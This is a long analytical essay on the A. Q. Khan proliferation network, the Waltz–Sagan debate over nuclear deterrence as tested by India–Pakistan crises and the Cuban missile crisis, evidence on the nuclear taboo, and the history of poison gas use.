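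In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes lax security. Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, with his employers' consent but without clearance. India tested its bomb in May 1974, and Khan wrote to Bhutto to offer his services. Late that year Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

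Those contacts let Pakistan buy what it could not make. Khan soon had his own laboratory, and in April 1978 it enriched uranium for the first time. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence, but he won on appeal two years later because he had never received a proper summons.

### How the network filled an order

By the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory was moving from its first centrifuge, the P-1, to the P-2, which has a steel rotor instead of an aluminium one and spins faster. This left it with spare P-1 parts. Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services thought he was still buying only for Pakistan and missed the change. His laboratory also published technical papers containing details that the United States and Europe would normally have classified. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and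 Future Proliferation Networks*, suggest these papers may also have served as advertising.

Khan's deputy was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had started out selling air conditioners to the laboratory. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) drew heavily on Tahir's account and described a network with no rigid hierarchy. Its middlemen were mostly European engineers and traders, some of whom had known Khan since his Dutch years. They placed orders with workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and elsewhere. A workshop typically imported the metal or subcomponents, made the part and shipped it to Dubai, falsely stating who would use it. The network repackaged it there, in a free trade zone with few controls, and sent it to the real customer.

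The best-documented workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian factory with about 30 permanent staff. It bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and no export rule covered the metal. According to the police, a Swiss consultant sent by Tahir took back each drawing once a component was finished, and took his computer's hard disk when he left. The staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. The police had some reason to treat the company leniently, because the prime minister's son was the largest shareholder in its parent group, but Albright and Hinderstein also thought its owners seemed unaware of the network.

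Malaysia's nuclear licensing board looked at photographs of the parts and said they could fit many industrial or household devices. The export control lists drawn up after India's nuclear test do little to stop a buyer who orders a centrifuge as many separate, ordinary-looking parts.

### What the customers got

Three countries bought from Khan, and several other governments turned him down. South Africa thought the price was too high, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2010) account of a discussion between Kroenig and David Albright. Iraq received an offer in late 1990, just after invading Kuwait, and suspected it was an American sting.

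| Customer | What it received | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings from about 1987, then parts and about 500 P-1 centrifuges | Developed its own models and built enrichment plants |
| North Korea | Drawings and about two dozen centrifuges, around 2000 | Had about 2,000 machines at one site by 2010 |
| Libya | 20 complete P-1s and parts for 200 more, two sample P-2s, many P-2 parts, about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, a machine workshop and a bomb design | Tested single machines and never enriched any uranium |

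Tahir told the police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, for two containers of used centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that 500 P-1 centrifuges could make only a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. The machines were more useful as models to copy. North Korea seems to have paid at least partly in missile technology, though the details remain uncertain.

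Libya wanted a complete centrifuge plant. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 P-2 centrifuges and later doubled the order, which would have given it enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to supply about a million parts. The CIA believed Khan had charged $100 million. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), published by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that when CIA officers mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

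### Why Libya never built a bomb

Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in January 1984. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that a senior official declined because the country lacked the necessary people and industry. A foreign expert was already helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, but when he left in 1992 they still had no working one. Libya made a deal with Khan in 1991, but a United Nations embargo interrupted it and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

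Libya tried again in 1995 and received complete P-1 machines in 1997, but did not run one successfully until October 2000. Its technicians then started building cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. They had finished none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

A lack of skill also held the network back. It never delivered a rotating part for the P-2, and the South African company that tried to make the steel rotors could not do it. The bomb design reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002. It appears to have been one that China had given Pakistan, with handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the design and concluded that the country could not make the components.

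Libya's case is an imperfect test of how much tacit knowledge matters, because the network collapsed before it had filled the order. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years with the network's continued help. The other two customers provide better evidence. Iran and North Korea bought far less than Libya and achieved far more, probably because they had engineers who could copy a sample machine and work out what was wrong with it. The network sent seven or eight Libyans to Spain for courses on how to run a lathe. Pakistan had a different kind of help in the 1980s, when, according to Kroenig, Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant they were helping with was fully operational.

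### The seizure, and why it took so long

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American officials wanted to keep watching Khan, so they twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States also needed Pakistan's help. Albright and Hinderstein fault the United States and its allies for failing to act on later evidence, including Khan's offer to Iraq, which inspectors discovered in the mid-1990s.

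By 2000 American intelligence had partly penetrated the network, and by 2003 it had informers inside. An early arrest would have warned suppliers whom the agencies had not yet identified. But while the agencies watched and waited, Libya received uranium hexafluoride in 2000 and 2001 and a bomb design some months later. It is unclear whether the agencies knew of these deliveries at the time.

On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers and removed them. The manifest listed "used machine parts", according to a later speech by President George W. Bush (CNN, 2004). The quantities on the Malaysian police's list total about 25,400 centrifuge parts, or some 2.5% of what Libya's order required. Even with informers, the searchers missed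 centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya. Libya handed them over.

The American and British governments kept the seizure secret and used it in talks with Libya as evidence they could show without exposing their informers. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme on 19 December. The American invasion of Iraq that March, which the US government had justified largely by Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons, may also have influenced the decision.

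Early in 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, that the United States would go public about Khan within weeks. Pakistan arrested Khan on 31 January. He confessed on television four days later, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but did not let foreign investigators interview him.

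Investigators could collect the centrifuges, but the designs were harder to collect. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form.

### New rules for private sellers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what governments may do, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which drew up the export lists, is voluntary. Malaysia was not a member, while South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced the group's rules poorly. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to outlaw proliferation to non-state actors and to maintain effective export controls. This extended the duty to control exports to countries outside the group, but it could not ensure that weak customs services would enforce the controls competently. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its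 members should be able to block exports of unlisted items they suspected were for a weapons programme, which would cover goods like SCOPE's aluminium.

The Proliferation Security Initiative, an agreement among 11 countries to stop and search suspicious cargo, began in May 2003, a few months before the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein credit it with stopping the BBC China. It had no organisation or budget of its own, and it depended on intelligence about which containers to search.

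### What Pakistan's leaders knew

Khan said in his confession that he had acted on his own, and Musharraf agreed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005) quotes Musharraf's explanation that the bomb programme could succeed only if it had total autonomy and nobody knew what it was doing. Musharraf had forced Khan out of the laboratory in March 2001 and later said that suspicions about Khan's dealings were a critical factor.

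Many experts found it hard to believe that the army, which ran the country, had not known about the transfers. Military officers from the laboratory travelled with Khan to North Korea. In 1999 the government published an advertisement on how to export nuclear equipment, including gas centrifuges. Aslam Beg, a former army chief, claimed Pakistan had wanted to limit American influence by strengthening America's enemies. Khan said another army chief, Jehangir Karamat, had known about the exchange with North Korea, but Karamat denied it. Kroenig calls the transfers to all three customers state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term".

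Albright takes a middle position. He thinks higher-level officials supported the centrifuge transfers to North Korea but did not approve the sales to Libya or most of those to Iran. This fits who benefited, since the army got missile technology from North Korea, while Libya's money went to Khan and his associates.

### Do states arm their enemies' enemies?

A balance-of-power explanation would treat the sales as Pakistani strategy. Kroenig has developed this explanation furthest. In a 2010 talk titled *Exporting the Bomb*, he argued that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones. A state that could invade a country loses the option of invading or threatening to invade once that country has a bomb. A state too weak to invade loses little, and may gain if the bomb constrains a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expects governments to help countries they could not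 have invaded anyway, especially when the two share an enemy. He expects less help from governments that depend on a superpower for their security.

He tested this in a 2009 article, also called *Exporting the Bomb*, using data on possible suppliers and recipients from 1951 to 2000. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that can make such material. The strategic conditions predicted who gave assistance, but economic motives did not. France, for example, helped Israel while Egypt's leader supported the revolt against French rule in Algeria, and China helped Pakistan against India.

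In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig found that such assistance made a country about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year. That estimate rests on China, Israel and Pakistan, and was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two of them. Only four of the 12 recipients on his list built a bomb, counting North Korea, which tested one after his data ended. Leon Sigal, who reviewed Kroenig's book in Pacific Affairs, also criticized the small number of cases. He pointed out that the Soviet Union helped China even though the Soviets were strong enough to fight a war there.

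Khan's sales only partly fit Kroenig's theory. As it would predict, Pakistan could not have invaded Libya or North Korea. But Pakistan's main enemy was India, which was not an enemy of Iran, Libya or North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Kroenig answers that the shared enemy was the United States, from which Pakistan was estranged before the attacks of September 2001. That explanation fits the 1990s but fits less well for 1987, when Khan made his first deal with Iran and Pakistan was receiving large amounts of American aid. Pakistan may still have found it easy to risk angering Washington, which needed its help in Afghanistan.

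Khan seems to have approached potential buyers more as a salesman than as a strategist. They included Iran and Iraq, which had fought each other for most of the 1980s, and Egypt, an American partner. If Albright is right, Libya should not be counted as a case of state assistance, and Kroenig's finding that money mattered little depends partly on counting private sales as government policy.

The theory also explains little about the European and South African middlemen, whose governments had no wish to arm Libya. Punishment might have deterred them, since they were working for money and could go to prison. But the network had links to businesses in more than 20 countries, and courts convicted very few of its members, as MacCalman (2016) notes in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*. In some cases, prosecutors did not know what investigators abroad had already learned about citizens of the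 prosecutors' own countries.

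## India and Pakistan: what a nuclear balance has and has not prevented

India and Pakistan have been rivals since 1947, when Britain divided its Indian empire between them. Both claim Kashmir, a Himalayan region split by a military boundary called the Line of Control. They fought over it in 1947 and 1965, and went to war again in 1971. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have clashed several times since. No other pair of nuclear states provides as many cases for testing whether fear of retaliation keeps rivals at peace.

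### Waltz's case for a slow spread

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that more nuclear states might make the world safer. Governments used to go to war because they hoped to win with bearable losses, and they often miscalculated, as in 1914. A government facing nuclear weapons doesn't need such careful estimates, because it knows it could lose several cities, and even a small chance of that outweighs most of what it could gain. Waltz thought leaders didn't have to be especially rational for this to work, as long as they were afraid of catastrophe.

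Waltz answered the usual worries about new nuclear states. He argued that very unstable governments can seldom sustain a long weapons programme, and that dictators such as Libya's Muammar Gaddafi talked wildly but grew careful when punishment threatened their rule. A weak state, in his view, would use its bomb only to save itself, which makes its threat easy to believe. But he did not want governments to hand the weapons out, because he thought rapid change could be destabilising. A slow spread would give each new owner time to learn what the weapons did and didn't allow.

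He also wrote that nuclear threats protect only what is clearly a state's own, and that "where territorial claims are shadowy and disputed, deterrent writs do not run." A fight over Kashmir, which both countries claim, therefore counts less against his theory than a fight over Lahore or Delhi would.

### Second-strike capability

Waltz argued that a deterrent force must appear able to strike back after an attack, must not have to fire early on what may be a false alarm, and must be protected against accidental or unauthorized use. He thought poor countries could meet these requirements with perhaps ten real weapons and ten dummies, because an attacker would have to find and destroy every real one.

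Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each weapon. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all n weapons is 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% for ten weapons, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty. India and Pakistan now each have more than 150 warheads, so by this arithmetic neither could hope to disarm the other.

But the attempts may not be independent. In the early 1970s the US Navy tapped an undersea cable that carried orders to the Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific, and could then trail each one with an attack submarine. The Soviet navy had posted a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor because of the cable. That one lapse exposed the whole fleet, which both sides had considered the safest part of the Soviet arsenal. Scott Sagan, Waltz's long-time opponent, uses this story to support a much gloomier view.

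### Sagan's case against it

Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book with Kenneth Waltz first published in 1995, starts from the fact that military organisations look after nuclear weapons. These organisations follow routines and have their own interests, and their members focus on their own part of the job. Sagan therefore expected the organisations to fall short of all the requirements for stable deterrence, even when their governments wanted to meet those requirements.

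He also argued that a state that gets the bomb first may attack its rival before the rival has one, and that military officers are more likely than civilians to favour such an attack. Officers tend to think that war is coming anyway, prefer offensive strategies, and leave the aftermath to politicians. In 1954 the head of the US Air Force, Nathan Twining, recommended attacking the Soviet Union before its nuclear forces grew, but President Eisenhower refused.

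Sagan also expects accidents in systems that are complex, so that nobody can foresee every way they might fail, and tightly coupled, so that nobody has time to step in once something goes wrong. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. The Indian and Pakistani arsenals are simpler than the superpowers' were, but the countries are neighbours, and a missile needs only minutes to arrive.

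Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, examines a crisis that began in late 1986, when India started an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. Pakistan alerted its own forces, and the two governments needed emergency talks to defuse the crisis. Most historians have treated it as a misunderstanding, but Sagan argues that India's army chief, Krishnaswami Sundarji, hoped to provoke Pakistan into giving him an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. Another Indian general, P. N. Hoon, later wrote that Brasstacks was a plan for war and that the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, didn't know. Gandhi did consider striking first during the crisis, but an adviser persuaded him that India had too much to lose.

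Hoon's memoir is one participant's account. These cases are good evidence that military officers push for preventive war but weaker evidence that they get it, because civilians overruled the officers each time. The accidents are harder to dismiss. In January 2001 an Indian plant manager showing a short-range missile to a visiting official touched the start button and launched it, killing a colleague. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile deep into Pakistan, and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested but didn't retaliate. Waltz could cite that restraint in support of his view, though Sagan could ask what would have happened if India had fired the missile during a crisis.

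### The stability–instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance could make small wars more likely, which is known as the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, either can risk a limited attack.

If B is the gain from a raid, N the cost of a nuclear war and r the chance that the raid leads to one, the condition for deterrence becomes

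B < r × N

With B = 10 and N = 10,000, r has to be above 0.1% to deter a raid. If each government comes to believe that the other will never escalate, and r falls to 0.01%, the expected nuclear loss from a raid is only 1 and the raid looks worthwhile. Waltz drew the opposite conclusion, that states able to make only small gains would have little reason to fight. Whether they do depends largely on how badly a government wants the small gain, and Pakistan's army has wanted Kashmir very badly.

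*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (S. Paul Kapur, 2005) argues that Snyder's logic doesn't quite fit Pakistan, which has the weaker conventional forces. If nuclear war were out of the question, India could answer a raid with its larger army. Pakistan can risk a raid because an Indian invasion might lead to nuclear war. It needs the risk of nuclear war to be low after its own attack and high after India's reply. Pakistan therefore reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, while India's stated policy is not to.

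### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999, a year after the tests, India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts on its side of the Line of Control near the town of Kargil. Pakistan's generals had apparently concluded that the nuclear balance let them take ground in Kashmir without much risk. At the height of the fighting, army leaders insisted there was "no chance" of it becoming a full-scale war.

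India attacked the posts for almost two months with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and more than 1,000 Indian and Pakistani soldiers died. But Indian forces stayed on their own side of the line. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee warned Washington that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellites detected India preparing tanks and heavy artillery in Rajasthan, far to the south. Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal". Indian officers later said Pakistan had begun to ready its nuclear forces.

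The war ended after Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington in July and agreed to withdraw. President Clinton promised to take a personal interest in Kashmir, mostly to help Sharif save face. By then Indian troops had recaptured several of the main peaks, so it is hard to say how much nuclear fear contributed to the retreat.

Pakistan had claimed that the men in the mountains were Kashmiri militants, but some of them carried Pakistani army identity cards, and India intercepted a telephone call in which the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, discussed the operation. Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October, and his government said that Sharif had lost his nerve. India's government said that its threat to widen the war had forced Pakistan to withdraw. Sagan worried that both governments had learned that the other side backs down when pushed.

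The best evidence for Waltz comes from comparing the 1965 war with the 1999 Kargil war. Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir both times, but only in 1965 did India respond by invading Pakistan across the international border towards Lahore. The most obvious change by 1999 was that both countries had nuclear weapons, though a wish for foreign sympathy also held India back. Kargil also counts against Waltz, since it was a war between two nuclear states and Pakistan may have started it because it had the bomb.

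### From mobilisation to air strikes

India spent the next two decades looking for ways to punish Pakistan without starting a major war. All three crises began with an attack that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan.

| Crisis | Trigger | How far it went | What stopped it | Rival accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Close to a million troops faced each other for months, without a war | American diplomacy and a Pakistani promise to stop militants crossing into Kashmir | India said its mobilisation had won the promise; Pakistan said its forces had deterred an invasion |
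| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Indian commandos raided across the Line of Control | Pakistan didn't retaliate | India announced "surgical strikes"; Pakistan said there had been none |
| 2019 | A bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama | India bombed undisputed Pakistani territory; Pakistan struck back and captured a pilot | Pakistan returned the pilot, under outside pressure | India claimed many dead militants and a downed F-16; Pakistan denied both |

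India took no military action after gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. In 2016, Pakistan denied India's claim that Indian troops had carried out strikes across the Line of Control. The denial helped both governments, because India could tell its voters that it had acted and Pakistan had nothing to avenge.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, and Pakistan called it a false flag operation (BASIC, *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis*, 2026). India released little evidence, but most foreign governments believed the accusation because of Pakistan's long history of supporting militant groups.

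The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early account by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it said belonged to terrorists. Two were in cities in Pakistan's Punjab, deeper than India had struck since 1971. India deliberately avoided Pakistani military targets, and it may have lost aircraft because it did not attack the air defences first. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six jets, and Clary found supporting evidence for up to four. At the end of the month, India's most senior military officer admitted some losses but rejected Pakistan's figure.

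Pakistan sent waves of drones over the next two nights, and India answered with drone attacks on air defences, including a radar at Lahore. This time denial made things worse, because Pakistan's military said publicly that it had launched no drones, so the Indian response looked to Pakistanis like a new attack. On the night of 9–10 May Pakistan fired ballistic missiles, and India hit at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase, just over a mile from the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said this strike "left us with no option but to retaliate", BusinessWorld reported. Clary warned in the same story that Pakistan may have seen more danger in the strike than India intended.

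Fewer than 200 people died in the four days, many of them from shelling along the Line of Control. The fighting was still the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil, according to *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025). On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

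American officials had become alarmed before the heaviest strikes, because of intelligence they haven't disclosed. Vice President J. D. Vance called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Pakistan's army chief. Pakistan's director of military operations then called his Indian counterpart on a hotline, and they agreed to stop that afternoon. Clary thinks that by then nobody could have said whose turn it was to retaliate. Either side could have found a reason to continue, but neither wanted to.

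Both countries declared victory. India says it settled the matter directly with Pakistan, without American mediation. President Trump says that without him there "would have been a nuclear war". His claim annoyed India, but *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) finds some truth in it.

Both governments kept choosing limited targets despite great public pressure, which supports Waltz's view. But he had expected new nuclear states to learn caution, and India has gone further in each of its last three responses. It raided just across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and hit airbases across Pakistan in 2025. South Asian Voices (2025) treats this escalation as an example of the stability–instability paradox, since each side believes that a crisis will stop short of nuclear use. Waltz also predicted that the bomb would save Pakistan from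 a ruinous conventional arms race with India, but in 2025 both countries fought with several weapons that neither had owned six years earlier.

### Cuba, 1962

Waltz's favourite example of nuclear caution was the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, both to protect the Cuban government and to offset the larger American arsenal. American spy planes photographed them in October, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The main alternative was an air strike, but the air force would promise to destroy only 90% of the missiles. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, so for years Americans believed that Khrushchev had backed down only because Kennedy stood firm.

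Both leaders were frightened and made concessions, as Waltz would expect, but they did not control everything their forces did. On 26 October officers at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched a test missile on schedule, although the air force had just put nuclear warheads on the nine missiles beside it. Nobody had considered how the launch might look to the Soviet Union. Two days later, radar operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida, because a technician had loaded a training tape into the live system. Sagan argues that no planner could have foreseen these combinations of events.

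The Soviet submarine B-59 came closer to disaster. On 27 October American destroyers found it near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were nearly flat and its crew were struggling in the heat. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the group of four submarines, happened to be travelling on B-59 and helped to calm him down.

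How close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain. Orlov gave his account decades later, and other submariners doubted parts of it. Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired. In either version, the decision was up to a few exhausted men whom neither leader could reach. Arkhipov too feared starting a nuclear war, which arguably supports Waltz, but he was aboard by luck.

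### What the statistics show

We can't tell from case studies how many wars there would have been without the bomb, so political scientists have also used statistics. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Robert Rauchhaus (2009) used yearly data up to 2000 to compare pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons, allowing for factors such as distance, alliances, trade and relative strength. Compared with pairs in which neither state had them, war was far less likely when both did and more likely when only one did. Pairs with two nuclear states also had more low-level disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

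In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) noticed that Rauchhaus's estimate was absurdly large, implying that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Rauchhaus had used a form of logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of war. His data contained no war between two nuclear states, so the best-fitting multiplier was zero, and the software returned an arbitrary number close to it. Using methods suited to such data, Bell and Miller found no statistically significant difference between nuclear pairs and others in either war or low-level conflict.

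A rough calculation shows why the data are weak evidence on whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Counting one year for each pair of nuclear-armed states, from the dates when each state got the bomb, gives a total of roughly 900 by 2000. Suppose that the weapons made no difference and that each pair had a one in 1,000 chance of war each year. The expected number of wars is then 0.9, and the chance of seeing none is 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 41%. Kargil passes the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, and counting it makes the total one, which is very close to the expected number.

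This makes the most quoted statistical support for a nuclear peace much weaker than it looks, but it doesn't refute Waltz. A one in 1,000 chance may be reasonable for Britain and China but is surely too low for the United States and the Soviet Union, and failing to detect an effect in so few cases doesn't show that there is none.

### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation can't easily explain why nuclear states have also not used nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. The United States fought North Vietnam for years and lost without using them. Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that a moral prohibition had developed against first use. She compared American decisions about Japan in 1945 with those in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and found that officials increasingly treated nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use. The minutes of a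 White House meeting in March 1953 record that Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that they felt constrained by it.

Other explanations fit some of these cases. In Korea, American commanders had few suitable targets and worried about a Soviet attack elsewhere. Waltz argued that a state that used the bomb, even against a country without nuclear weapons, could never be sure how other nuclear powers would react.

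In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans felt a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Respondents read an invented news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either kind would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers randomly varied only the chance that the conventional strike would work.

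| Chance of success, nuclear strike | Chance of success, conventional strike | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 90% | 70% | Just under 40% |
| 90% | 45% | About 51% |

When the two options worked equally well, four in five people chose the conventional one, which suggests some aversion to nuclear use. But that aversion weakened quickly once the nuclear strike had a military advantage. Approval was higher still when participants were told that the president had already ordered the nuclear strike, reaching about three quarters in the last version. Opponents mostly feared setting a precedent, which is a worry about consequences and hardly a taboo in Tannenwald's sense.

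The experiment is stronger evidence about voters than about presidents. Choosing an option in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, while leaders must also think about allies, officers and how history will judge them. Tannenwald's evidence concerns officials, some of whom may have felt the prohibition more strongly than the public does. Still, it would be unwise to rely on public opinion to stop a president who thought a nuclear strike would work.

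### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence, a taboo or luck could each explain that record, and all three may have contributed. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks that even the superpowers' avoidance of war with each other had more than enough causes, including memories of the Second World War and both sides' ability to get most of what they wanted without fighting. The 1945 bombings don't help separate these explanations, because Japan could not retaliate in kind and there was no taboo yet.

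We can infer little about the size of the risk from the length of the record. If the chance of nuclear use were the same every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without any would be as follows.

| Chance of use each year | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record makes an annual risk of 5% very unlikely. But the record is only about twice as probable if the risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%, so someone who first thought those two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by roughly two to one. The Arms Control Wonk post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

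## Poison gas: where fear of retaliation held and where it did not

Poison gas is a better case than nuclear weapons for studying why some owners of a weapon use it and others hold back. Nuclear weapons have long gone unused, so they don't allow that comparison. Many states have owned gas, several have used it, and a few have used it against one enemy but not another. Gas is also much easier to make than a nuclear bomb, because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical and gas requires no material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium.

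### Why both sides used gas in the First World War

In the Hague Declaration of 1899, European governments promised not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell yet. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant.

The German army fired shells filled with irritants at the British in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915, with little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers directed by the chemist Fritz Haber opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016) calls the attack devastating for the unprepared defenders, although the Germans failed to exploit it. According to *Germany's Use of Chemical Warfare in World War I*, Germany argued that the Hague ban covered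 shells but not cylinders, and that France had broken it first. Britain had condemned German gas, but according to the National Army Museum it used chlorine itself at Loos, five months after Ypres. This was much faster than the Soviet Union's copying of the atomic bomb, which took four years.

The Allies had no gas ready, and German planners doubted that Allied industry could soon catch up, so fear of retaliation did not prevent the first attack. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a neighbouring German army, objected that the enemy would copy the weapon and that the wind in Flanders usually blew towards the Germans.

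By 1916 both sides had gas, but the threat of retaliation still gave neither a reason to stop. The chance of being punished anyway, q in the condition B < (p − q) × C, had become very high. Suppose an army gains 10 by using gas and loses 100 if it is gassed. Before anyone has used gas, an army that expects certain retaliation if it uses gas, and safety if it doesn't, will refrain because 10 is less than 100. Once the enemy is using gas every week, an army that stops still has, say, a 95% chance of being gassed. Stopping would avoid an expected loss of only 5, so the army carries on. Gas masks weakened the threat further by lowering C, the harm from being gassed.

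Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war, roughly 1% of the military dead, and injured around a million more.

### Attacks on people who could not reply

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate, which made the protocol in practice a promise not to use gas first. States have still used chemical weapons in almost every decade since the First World War, according to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons*. When the best-known attacks began, the victims had no gas of their own to retaliate with.

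| Attacker and victims | Date | Estimated toll | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, in Ethiopia | 1935–36 | Up to 15,000 casualties | League of Nations sanctions over the invasion, which left out oil and ended in 1936 |
| Japan, in China | 1937–45 | Perhaps 80,000 casualties, including 10,000 dead, by Chinese counts | An American threat to retaliate in 1942, never carried out |
| Iraq, against Iran | 1983–88 | 50,000 to 100,000 casualties | UN investigators confirmed the use in 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq until 1986 |
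| Iraq, at Halabja | March 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 dead | A Security Council resolution that named no culprit |
| Syria, at Ghouta | August 2013 | About 1,400 dead, though some counts are much lower | Threatened air strikes, then a disarmament deal |
| Syria, at Khan Shaykhun | April 2017 | About 90 dead | American cruise missiles fired at one airbase |

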